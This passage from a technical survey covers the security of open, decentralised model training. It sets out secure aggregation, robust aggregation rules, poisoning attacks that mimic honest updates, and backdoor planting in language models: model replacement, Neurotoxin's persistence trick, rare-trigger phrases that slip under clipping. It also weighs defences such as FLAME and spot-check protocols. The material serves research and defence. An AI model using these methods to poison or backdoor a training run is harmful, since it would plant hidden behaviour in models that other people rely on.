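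If Carla's connection fails before she sends her number, the masks no longer cancel. The server has 23 + 89, which wraps to 12, although Ana's and Ben's updates add up to 7. To prepare for this, every participant splits the secret key used to compute their masks into shares and gives them to the others. With a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line. If Carla's key is 40, she might choose the line 40 + 7x, give Ana the value at x = 1, which is 47, and give Ben the value at x = 2, which is 54. Any key is possible given only one of these points, but both together determine the line and therefore the key. Ana and Ben send their shares to the server, which reconstructs Carla's key, computes her masks of 81 and 24, and subtracts them from 12, which wraps to 7.

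This creates another problem if Carla was only slow. When her 3 arrives, the server already knows her masks and can calculate that her update was 8. Participants therefore add a second, personal mask and distribute shares of that too. The others reveal the shares of the pairwise key for anyone who drops out, and the shares of the personal mask for anyone whose update arrives in time. They never reveal both for the same person, so a late update stays hidden.

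Bonawitz and colleagues reported that with their secure aggregation protocol, 1,024 participants with about a million 16-bit numbers each would need to send 1.73 times as much data as they would without it. Zhu and colleagues objected that secure aggregation works only on whole numbers, but participants can scale their updates and round them to whole numbers first.

Compression is a bigger obstacle to secure aggregation in open runs. Masking would put a random-looking number in every position, including those that Covenant-72B's participants leave out. Sending all 72 billion as 16-bit numbers at 110 megabits per second would take almost three hours, whereas a round's communication takes about 70 seconds with compression. Participants could agree on a smaller set of positions beforehand, but then each participant could no longer choose to send its own largest values.

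Even a perfect secure aggregation protocol reveals the sum of the updates, which is an update from a larger batch and may still leak a little. To address this, each participant can add a small amount of noise, so that the sum contains enough noise for differential privacy.

### What secrecy costs in integrity

Suppose Carla wants to damage the model and enters 58 instead of 8. She then sends 53 instead of 3, which looks no more suspicious than 3 would. The server gets a total of 65 and may suspect that something is wrong. But it can't identify Carla or remove her contribution, so it has to either accept the round or throw out everyone's work.

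Hiding individual updates also prevents the server from comparing them to find outliers, as many robust aggregation rules do, so it would not be able to distinguish the enlarged updates of a model replacement attack from any others. The server can't pay participants according to the quality of their work, and if someone discovers a backdoor months later, no one can trace it to the updates that introduced it.

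Cryptographers have tried to check updates without revealing them. In *RoFL* (2023), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues have each participant attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update stays within a limit, set either on the size of each entry or on the update's length as a vector. The proof convinces the server without disclosing the update. *EIFFeL* (2022), by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, allows a wider range of checks. Each participant splits its update into shares for the others, who jointly verify that the update passes a public test, and the server adds up only the updates that pass. With 100 participants, 10% of them attackers, a small digit-recognition model reached the accuracy of an unattacked one, and training took 2.4 seconds per round.

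Such checks take more computation as models grow. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) cut participants' communication more than thirtyfold compared with earlier work on checking inputs, but a participant with 250,000 16-bit numbers still needed up to 80 seconds of computation. If that time grew in proportion to the size of the update, 72 billion numbers would take about nine months. Large-scale hardware and compression would reduce this greatly, but a Covenant-72B round lasts only about 20 minutes.

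An update that plants a backdoor can also pass a check on its length. Testing whether a hidden update improves the model's predictions would require a proof about running the language model itself, which takes far more computation than measuring a length.

### When the training text is public

If all the training text is public, an attacker who reconstructs it from an update gets text that anyone could have downloaded. Secure aggregation and noise would then protect no one's data, and dropping them lets the coordinator measure, score, store and exclude individual updates.

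The group that trained Covenant-72B had already built a system on this basis. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system for a permissionless run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each participant writes its pseudo-gradients to cloud storage and publishes the key needed to read them. A validator can then apply one participant's pseudo-gradient to a copy of the model and measure how much the model improves. This test would be impossible under secure aggregation.

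The decision changes when the training text is private or licensed. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that decentralised training is especially exposed to privacy attacks, but their examples concern fine-tuning in fields such as medicine and law. If a hospital joined an open run with its own records, its part of the run would be federated learning, and its updates would need protection. Several such institutions could combine their updates through secure aggregation and submit the sum as one update. The coordinator could inspect that sum and reject it as a whole, and would still see everyone else's updates individually.

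Hiding participants' updates from one another would do little to protect licensed text that the organiser sends them, because they already have readable copies. If the organiser releases the weights, the finished model may also reproduce memorised passages, which secure aggregation does not prevent.

Hiding updates briefly is useful even when the data is entirely public, because participants can copy a visible update and submit it as their own work, or use others' updates to calculate a more precise attack. Encrypting each update until the submission deadline would prevent both, and the coordinator could still inspect every update afterwards.

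### Using updates to check which text a participant used

An organiser might want to use gradient leakage to check whether participants trained on their assigned text. This is easier than stealing data, because the organiser already knows which text should be there. DAGER's test, which checks whether a given token was in the batch, seems suited to this, but it works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the embedding has dimensions. When the gradient spans the whole embedding space, every token in the vocabulary passes. The organiser could request a plain gradient on one small batch, but a participant could supply it honestly and then train on something else.

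Gauntlet uses a cruder signal that still works on large batches. Training on a piece of text usually improves predictions on that text slightly more than on other text. The validator takes a small step β along participant i's pseudo-gradient Δᵢ and measures how much the loss L, the model's prediction error, falls on some data D:

gain(D) = L(w, D) − L(w − βΔᵢ, D)

It calculates this gain for the participant's assigned text and for random text. The comparison counts as +1 if the assigned text gained more and −1 if it gained less, and the validator keeps a running average μ:

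new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(gain(assigned) − gain(random))

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. An honest participant's average should rise above zero, while the average should stay close to zero for a participant who ignored the assignment or copied someone else's update. Lidin and colleagues used this data check in a live run of 20,000 rounds. Their controlled simulations tested a separate rating on participants who processed extra data or fell out of sync. They therefore don't show how reliably the data check catches someone who ignores the assigned text.

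The check also can't rule out additional data. A participant can train on the assigned text, add some poisoned documents, and still get a good score.

It may also be slow. Suppose an honest participant wins the comparison 60% of the time. Telling that apart from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 100 comparisons. Lidin and colleagues' validators could evaluate five participants per round, so in a run with 20 participants, 100 comparisons of each would take about 400 rounds. That is a small part of a 20,000-round run, but INTELLECT-1 had only about 930 rounds.

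## Combining updates when some participants are hostile

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one hostile participant can control any weighted sum of updates in which its own weight isn't zero. If the organiser averages the updates, with equal or unequal weights, that participant can therefore replace the whole model. An organiser who can see every update can instead use a robust aggregation rule, which drops, shrinks or outvotes updates that look unusual.

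### The main rules, worked on five numbers

Suppose five participants send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 for one of the model's weights, and the last participant is hostile. The mean is −3.2, which has the wrong sign. In the formulas below, R participants send updates Δᵢ, and at most f of them are hostile.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each weight separately and takes the middle one, here 1.0. The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It removes the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest:

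trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (R − 2f)

With f = 1 it removes 1.1 and −20, and the other three values average 0.97.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. It gives each participant a score and uses only the update with the lowest score:

score(i) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the R − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

In the example, each participant's score uses its two nearest neighbours. The two who sent 1.0 score 0.01, those who sent 1.1 and 0.9 score 0.02, and the hostile one scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0. The score leaves out distant updates because otherwise one hostile participant could send an extreme update that drags the centre of the group far away, and an accomplice could submit that centre and have it chosen.

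Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit τ, keeps its direction, and then averages:

clipped Δᵢ = Δᵢ × min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ‖)

With a limit of 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.4. Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measures lengths from the middle of the group instead of from zero. It looks for the point x where the clipped differences cancel out:

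Σ (Δᵢ − x) × min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ − x‖) = 0

The server starts from a guess and keeps moving it by the average clipped difference. With τ = 1 it ends at 0.75, where the hostile participant pulls down by 1 and the four honest ones together pull up by 1. With τ = 0.1 it ends at 0.97.

| Rule | Result | Hostile participants it allows among 20 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | None | Everyone is honest |
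| Median | 1.0 | 9 | The middle honest value is close to the honest average |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 9, if set to expect that many | As for the median, plus a correct limit on f |
| Krum | 1.0 | 8 | Honest updates are very alike, plus a correct limit on f |
| Norm clipping | 0.4 | No fixed number; each adds at most τ/20 to the mean | Harmful updates are long |
| Centred clipping | 0.75 | Fewer than half; each pulls with a force of at most τ | A well-chosen τ |

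Krum's guarantee holds only if the noise in honest updates is small compared with the length of the true gradient. With one hostile participant among 20, the limit under Blanchard and colleagues' formula is about 15% of that length, so two honest updates would typically point within about 12 degrees of each other. With four hostile participants, the limit is about 10%. An organiser could use a trial run to check whether its pseudo-gradients are that close together.

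Krum also discards the updates of everyone it doesn't pick. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the rules on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a variant that picks several updates and averages them, reached 86.2%. Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it was robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They also tightened the known bounds for Krum itself.

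### Failures without any attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues found that several of these rules can give wrong results even when every participant is honest. Suppose an odd number of participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected value is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many participants there are.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed the same problem with handwritten digits. Half of the training examples were of one digit, a quarter were of a second, and so on. Most updates in any round came from the two most common digits, so the median and Krum kept choosing those updates, and the model never learned the other eight. They warn against using these rules on language tasks, where a few examples produce much larger gradients than the rest.

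Long rounds of local training reduce this problem. A Covenant-72B participant trains on millions of tokens before sending an update, so the update mixes common and rare material. But if a subject appears in only a handful of documents, just one or two of 20 participants may train on it in a round, and a median would tend to discard what they learned.

### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

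The designers of the early rules expected hostile updates to be far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that keeps hostile updates close to the honest ones. The attacker controls several participants, trains honestly on all of them, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of their updates for each weight. All of the attacker's participants then submit the mean plus z standard deviations.

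To choose z, the attacker works out how many honest participants must have values further above the mean than its own. Among 50 participants a majority is 26, so an attacker that controls 24 needs two such honest participants. In a normal distribution, the top 4% of values are more than 1.75σ above the mean. If the attacker sets z to 1.75, its value will probably be the median.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR10 model with 51 participants, about a fifth of them hostile, and a shift of 1σ. The model lost 28% of its accuracy with plain averaging, 45% with the trimmed mean, 66% with Krum, and 52% with Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a group of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of them. With Krum, it lost 33% even when only one participant in 20 was hostile. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to about 0.2σ, but it gives no protection against a participant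 who sends enormous numbers. The same technique can plant backdoors.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks against particular combining rules. Their attacker estimates which way each weight would move without an attack, then looks for updates that push the combined result as far as possible the other way. Against Krum, the attacker's participants send nearly identical updates, so that each update has close neighbours and gets a good score. The table gives error rates for a digit-recognition network when 20 of 100 participants were hostile and the attacker could see only those participants' data.

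| Rule | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% |
| Median | 6% | 28% |

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) turned this into a general recipe. The attacker starts from an average of honestly computed updates, picks a harmful direction, and searches for the longest step in that direction that the rule will still accept. On CIFAR10, the attack reduced accuracy by 45.6 percentage points without seeing any honest participant's update. In the same test, Baruch and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 30.0 points, and Fang and colleagues' by 11.8. When the attacker also didn't know which rule the server used, the new attack still reduced accuracy by 44.5 points.

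Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer. Hostile updates must push in a shared direction to do much damage, so the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. It uses only a subset of the weights because the full calculation would be too large. In their CIFAR10 tests, the worst loss of accuracy fell from 36.8 points to 6.1, even against an attack designed for this defence. The guarantee requires honest participants to have similar data, which is more likely in an open run than in a group of hospitals.

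These attacks are more limited when fewer participants are hostile. Among 20 participants a majority is 11, so an attacker controlling four needs seven honest updates to lie further from the mean than its own, and Baruch and colleagues' calculation gives a z of only 0.39. A lone attacker gets a z of zero. Larger values can still work, since their own CIFAR10 test used about twice the z that the calculation would allow and did heavy damage. But the size of the shift also depends on σ, the spread of the honest updates, which stays small when participants train on random shards of one corpus.

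### Small pushes over many rounds

An attacker can repeat a shift that is too small to distinguish from the noise in a single round, and the shifts can add up. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this defeats every rule that uses only the current round's updates, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping used alone. With enough participants, any such rule will have an error on some training problems that is proportional to the hostile share of participants multiplied by the variance of the honest noise, however long training lasts.

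One defense is for each participant to send a running average of its updates. The random noise in honest updates mostly cancels out over many rounds, but an attacker's consistent push in one direction remains. If the average keeps nine-tenths of its old value each round, noise that is independent between rounds shrinks to about 23% of its original size. An attacker hiding in that noise then has to make smaller changes to avoid standing out.

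DiLoCo's outer momentum doesn't average each participant's updates separately, because the server applies it after combining them. The coordinator of an open run could, however, keep a running average for each participant. For a model of 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that takes 144 gigabytes per participant, or about 2.9 terabytes for 20, which is a manageable amount of storage.

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, because their method fails if hostile ones can change identity every round. Whitelisted runs already do this, but in a permissionless run an attacker could leave whenever its record looked bad and return under a new name.

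### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that most of this research assumed impossible attackers. In attack papers, the attacker commonly controlled up to 25% of participants. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each, and the attacker would have to break into every one, avoid malware detection and keep updating its software to match Google's. An attacker able to do all this could make more money from bank fraud.

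One study estimated that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires control over the device's software. It then tested existing attacks and stronger new ones against plain averaging.

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
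| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems generous, since one hostile participant in 10,000 lowered the handwriting model's accuracy by ten points. Their case for simple defences is much stronger. With robust rules in place, hostile participants making up 1% of the total lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as rules that need far more computation. These results cover attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors that leave it unchanged.

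Later papers tried to make large attacks easier. *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) argues that earlier attacks were weak because hostile participants coordinated only within single rounds, so its participants push consistently across rounds. They are fake and can run in phone emulators, so nobody has to break into a real phone, though checks on the devices could expose them. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) instead considers malware that spreads to many phones and alters each one's updates without contacting the others. It reports getting past eight defences on six datasets. This answers the objection about coordination, but the attacker still has to infect many phones.

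Attacking an open run is much easier. One participant in a round of 20 makes up 5% of the round, 500 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Cruz estimates that the hardware Covenant-72B required of each participant costs $50 an hour, so four participants would cost about $200 an hour.

The critique also assumes that the service can stop Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. That assumption may not hold in a permissionless run. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in the other case they discuss, a group of banks or hospitals bound by contracts and using professionally maintained software. Whitelisted runs are closer to that case.

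### Why differing data makes defence harder

Suppose four hospitals send 1 for some weight and a fifth sends 5. The right average is 1.8 if the fifth is honest and has unusual patients, but 1 if it is hostile. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 1.4, which is off by 0.4 either way. If the fifth hospital sends 9 instead, that error grows to 0.8.

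Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, express this limit as a formula. For a broad class of training problems, the extra loss that any method must accept is of the order of

(f/R) × (ζ²/μ)

Here ζ² is the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. If the honest participants' gradients are twice as far apart, the unavoidable loss is four times as large.

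Robust rules can do worse than averaging when honest participants hold very different data. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten participants images of a different handwritten digit, and one participant mislabelled its images. Participants exchanged models only with their neighbours. In one of the two network layouts tested, a weighted average beat all five robust rules.

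Organisers of open runs can largely avoid this limit by assigning random shards, which keeps ζ close to zero. Farhadkhani and colleagues' formula has a second term, though, for cases where a fraction b/m of every participant's examples is corrupt:

(b/m) × (σ²/μ)

where σ² measures how much gradients vary from one example to another. Shuffling doesn't shrink this term. If someone has planted poisoned pages in the public corpus, shuffling spreads them evenly over all the shards, so comparing participants won't reveal them. Language models don't satisfy the conditions of the proof, so the formulas show what matters but can't predict the damage.

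### Arbitrary updates compared with poisoned data

Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether defending against Byzantine participants is excessive when most real attackers might only poison their data. They found that it isn't. The limit in ζ holds even if hostile participants only poison their data. A trimmed mean combined with momentum gets close to that limit even if they send arbitrary updates, so by this measure a defense against poisoning alone could do little better.

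Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, first released in 2025, found a difference in how well the model handles new data. They measured how much the trained model can change when someone replaces a single honest training example. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do well on its training data and badly elsewhere. For convex problems, which are simpler than neural networks, hostile participants add an amount of this sensitivity proportional to:

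| Attack | At least a third of participants hostile, but clearly under half | Fewer than a third hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | f/(R − f) | f/(R − f) |
| Byzantine | √(f/(R − f)) | At most √(f/(R − f)) |

With eight hostile participants among 20, the expressions come to 0.67 and 0.82. The Byzantine figure grows much faster as the hostile share approaches half, because a Byzantine participant can watch the run and change its behaviour when an honest update changes slightly, whereas someone who poisons data has to choose the poisoned data before training starts. Boudou and colleagues have no matching lower bound when fewer than a third of participants are hostile, so they haven't proved a gap in the range that matters most to an organiser. The result may also matter less in pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once or a few times and so has less opportunity to depend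 on single examples.

### Small groups, rings and sparse messages

Robust aggregation is easier in an open run when the updates are similar, but one feature that makes it harder is the small number of contributors. Suppose a fifth of a large pool of participants is hostile and the run picks 20 at random each round. The average round has four hostile participants, but 37% of rounds have five or more, which is beyond Bulyan's limit. About 1% have nine or more, which is beyond Krum's limit, and a run of 5,500 rounds, like Covenant-72B's, would have about 55 of these. An organiser could set the trimmed mean to handle eight attackers, but it would then discard the eight highest and eight lowest values for each weight and average only the remaining four.

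The rules take little computation when there are few participants. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its computation grows with the square of the number of participants, but 20 participants form only 190 pairs.

Ring all-reduce, the method INTELLECT-1 used, is a more basic obstacle. Participants pass along a running total, so nobody has the separate values that a median or Krum needs. Relying on participants to clip their own updates doesn't solve this, because a hostile one wouldn't do it. Butterfly all-reduce avoids the problem with a similar amount of network traffic. It divides the update into slices and assigns each participant one slice to combine. That participant receives everyone's separate values for the slice and can apply a median, a trimmed mean or centred clipping to them.

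Sparse messages undermine the median and the trimmed mean. Covenant-72B's participants sent only one value in 64 and left the rest at zero. The median at any position is therefore zero unless more than half of them choose that position. If 20 participants chose positions at random, a trimmed mean that removed two values from each end would return zero for at least 99.6% of positions. Honest participants' choices overlap more than random ones, but probably not enough for the median to work. Taking the median only among those who sent a value for a position is worse, because an attacker who picks a position nobody else chose then sets the result alone.

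When honest messages are sparse, Krum can choose a participant who sent nothing. Suppose every honest message has length 1 and no two have nonzero values in the same position. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, but the squared distance from each to an empty message is 1, so Krum would choose the empty message.

Norm clipping needs only the norm of each message, so compression doesn't interfere with it. Covenant-72B's scaling by the median norm is a method of this type.

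Public data also lets a server test each update on validation data and reject those that raise the loss, which most federated servers can't do. When Fang and colleagues tested this defence, it worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum. Mouri and colleagues likewise found that a trusted dataset helps a server resist their attack, but objected that servers in federated learning aren't allowed to hold such data.

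### A protocol for open collaborations

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed an early protocol for strangers who train a model together on public data without a trusted server. They combined a robust rule with spot checks. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. A public random number determines which examples each participant must use.
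2. Each participant computes its gradient, divides it into slices, and publishes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each slice.
3. The participants exchange slices by butterfly all-reduce, and each combines its slice with centred clipping.
4. Together they generate a random number that nobody can predict or control. It selects a few validators and the participants they will check.
5. Instead of computing a new gradient for the next step, each validator repeats the work of the participant it is checking and compares the result with the published hashes.

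If a validator accuses someone, all the others repeat the calculation too. They ban the accused if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false. Another test catches participants who combine their slice dishonestly. The clipped differences must add up to zero, and the test checks this along a random direction, so each participant publishes only one number per slice. Newcomers must compute honest gradients for some time before their work counts, so each fake identity requires real computation.

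Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier with 16 participants, seven of them hostile. The hostile participants behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. The protocol usually banned all seven within 150 steps, and the model recovered. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack except the one from Baruch and colleagues, which required two validators, an eighth of the group's computing power. The ordinary robust rules they compared it with failed against most of the attacks.

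They also pretrained a language model, ALBERT-large, again with seven of 16 participants hostile. Recovering from the attacks took much less time than restarting training would have. But the main language test left out the two attacks most likely to get past clipping, Baruch and colleagues' and another subtle one, because both would have required an extra round of communication at every step.

Baruch and colleagues' CIFAR10 model has about a million parameters, ALBERT-large has about 18 million, and Covenant-72B has 4,000 times as many as ALBERT-large. Covenant-72B trained successfully with limits on the size of updates, which suggests that such limits don't prevent a model of that scale from learning, but doesn't show that they would stop a capable attacker.

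Gorbunov and colleagues' spot checks are harder to transfer to a DiLoCo-style run than their clipping. Their validators recompute a single gradient from weights and examples that everyone knows, whereas a validator in a DiLoCo-style run would have to repeat a whole round from the participant's private state. Checks would also take longer to catch anyone. If an honest validator checked one of 20 participants at random each round, a participant who cheated in every round would be caught after 20 rounds on average, or about seven hours at Covenant-72B's pace, and only the aggregation rule would limit the damage until then.

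## Planting and detecting hidden behaviour through updates

Sabotage makes a model perform worse, so an organiser who keeps measuring the model's loss will eventually notice it. A backdoor leaves nearly all of the model's behaviour unchanged, and an attacker who plants one usually wants the training run to succeed, because a backdoor is worthless if nobody uses the model.

### Why tests of loss miss a backdoor

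Let p be the share of the test text that a backdoor affects. The average loss then changes by:

p × (rise in loss on affected text) + (1 − p) × (change on all other text)

A careful attacker keeps the second term close to zero by also training on ordinary text. Suppose a test set has 10 million tokens, the trigger occurs in it ten times, and each time the backdoor raises the loss on the next token by 10, an enormous error. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is one part in 200,000 if the average is about 2. If the attacker made up the trigger, p is zero and ordinary test text won't reveal the backdoor at all.

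In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy of a small next-word prediction model before and after a 40-round attack. Accuracy fell from 16.65% to between 16.4% and 16.5%. When they attacked GPT-2, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 30.3% because honest participants were still improving the model.

The guarantees behind robust aggregation do not rule out backdoors either. The bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved limits the average loss on honest participants' data, which a backdoor barely changes.

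### The founding experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement, in which one participant scales up its update, on two tasks. For image classification, they divided the CIFAR10 photographs among 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had pictures with these features. For next-word prediction, they trained a model with 10 million parameters on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. One of the attacker's aims was to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

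In both tasks, one update from one participant immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. The success rate then declined gradually. Poisoning the data without scaling the update had no effect in a single round. In the photograph task, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but could only poison data. A single update could carry ten backdoor sentences, each of which worked at least 90% of the time.

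An obvious objection is that the server would notice such a large update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attacker minimise a combined loss:

α × (loss on ordinary and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the update looks)

An attacker that knows the server's test for unusual updates can use that test as the second term. The variety in phone users' data also helps hide the update.

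Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) removed that advantage in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* by giving all participants similar data, as an open run would. Ten participants trained a classifier on pictures of clothing, and one of them tried to make it mistake a particular sandal for a sneaker. After three rounds, the shared model made the mistake with high confidence.

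They then considered a server that checks whether each update would make the model much less accurate and whether it is unusually far from the other updates. These checks could catch the simple attack in every round. An attacker who also trained for accuracy and closeness to the other updates passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, and one who alternated between planting the mistake and disguising it avoided detection in almost all rounds. However, the accuracy check was loose, because it tolerated a gap of 10%.

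Robust aggregation did little better. Krum chose the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. It can even help an attacker, because it uses a single update instead of averaging, so a backdoored update it picks takes full effect without the attacker scaling it up. With median aggregation, the model made the intended mistake with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds.

### The dispute over clipping

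Sun, Kairouz and colleagues objected in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that these experiments gave honest participants no correct examples of the inputs under attack. They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 of them taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest participants could hold correctly labelled copies of those 7s. The attack worked much less well when attackers made up less than 1% of participants.

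Norm clipping, which limits the length of each update, stopped the backdoor almost entirely. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 defeated the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. A limit of 5 was too high, but adding a little random noise helped. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit, but conceded that better attacks might exist, especially ones spread over several rounds.

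*Attack of the Tails* tested attacks that plant hidden behaviour on inputs that are very rare in training data. In one, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, the attacker completed sentences about Athens with negative words. Training by honest participants does little to correct such mistakes, so a small update is enough to plant them.

Attackers who controlled their own training and attacked once every ten rounds got past all five defences tested, including clipping, weak noise, Krum and Multi-Krum. Attackers who could only poison their data still got past clipping, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them in the tests on photographs. The attack weakened when honest participants held half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, but it remained fairly strong.

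Measurements by Bagdasaryan and colleagues help explain why backdoors with rare triggers need only small updates. The update that taught the model "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Changing "is" to the rarer word "tastes" halved that to 26.7, while changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. The easiest backdoor to fit under a clipping limit therefore pairs a rare trigger with a common response.

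Clipping also seems to protect text models less well than image models. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), it cut a CIFAR10 backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, but three Reddit backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time. Sun and colleagues were right that clipping works against large, crude updates, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only the embeddings of rare words. Clipping hardly reduced its final success rate, and noise strong enough to interfere with the main task still left the rate at about 75%.

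### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest training can erase a backdoor after the attacker leaves, because later updates may change the weights the attacker altered. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still describes this as possible when only one participant attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and found that backdoors planted very early disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early updates are large and share a direction, so they overwrite more of what the attacker changed.

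Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to make backdoors last longer. Most of the change from honest participants falls on a small fraction of the weights, so the attacker finds the weights that moved most in the previous round's combined update and avoids changing them. The table shows how many rounds passed after the attacker left before the backdoor's success rate fell below 50%. The tests used the small next-word model, with ten participants per round, one of them hostile during the attack, and clipping throughout.

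| Trigger | Length of attack | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People in [a place] are" | 40 rounds | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| "People in [a place] are" | 100 rounds | 55 rounds | 235 rounds |
| "Roads in [a place] are" | 40 rounds | 18 rounds | 54 rounds |
| "Roads in [a place] are" | 100 rounds | 159 rounds | 173 rounds |

Persistence helped the attacker about as much as using Neurotoxin did. In a test with a different trigger, noise cut the lifespan of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, but an ordinary backdoor lasted only 13 rounds with the same noise. Another Neurotoxin backdoor, in a digit classifier, survived for thousands of rounds.

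Honest training erased backdoors from GPT-2 much more slowly than from the small model, and Neurotoxin added little on GPT-2 because the ordinary attack's backdoors already lasted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's greater capacity. The experiments in *Attack of the Tails* also suggest that size matters, since wider networks were easier to backdoor than narrow ones. However, the attack on the small model began at round 2,000 and the one on GPT-2 at round 0, so size may not fully explain the difference.

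### Defences and their weaknesses

A server that can see individual updates can group them by direction and discard those outside the main group. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME* that this fails if the number of groups is fixed, because an attacker can plant more backdoors at once than there are groups, and at least one will probably be grouped with the honest updates. Their system lets the number of groups vary and assumes that fewer than half of the participants are hostile.

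Nguyen and colleagues concede that no grouping method can catch everything, because attackers control both the direction and the length of their updates. FLAME therefore also clips the remaining updates and adds noise to the result, which they report removed backdoors with a negligible effect on ordinary performance. In *Partner in Crime*, Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024) later strengthened attacks that make a model confuse one class with another. Against FLAME, the strengthened attacks had success rates between 2.9% and 63.5% higher, in relative terms, than the original attacks, so some of the original attacks must already have been succeeding.

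Clipping and noise need no grouping and work even under secure aggregation. But in rounds of 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants. Settings strict enough to stop them also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. *CRFL* (2021) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that all the attackers act once, in the same round, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who makes small changes over many rounds.

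Another approach compares each participant's update with one that the server computes on a small, clean reference set. In *FLTrust* (2020), an update earns more trust the more closely its direction matches the server's:

trust = max(0, cosine of the angle between the two updates)

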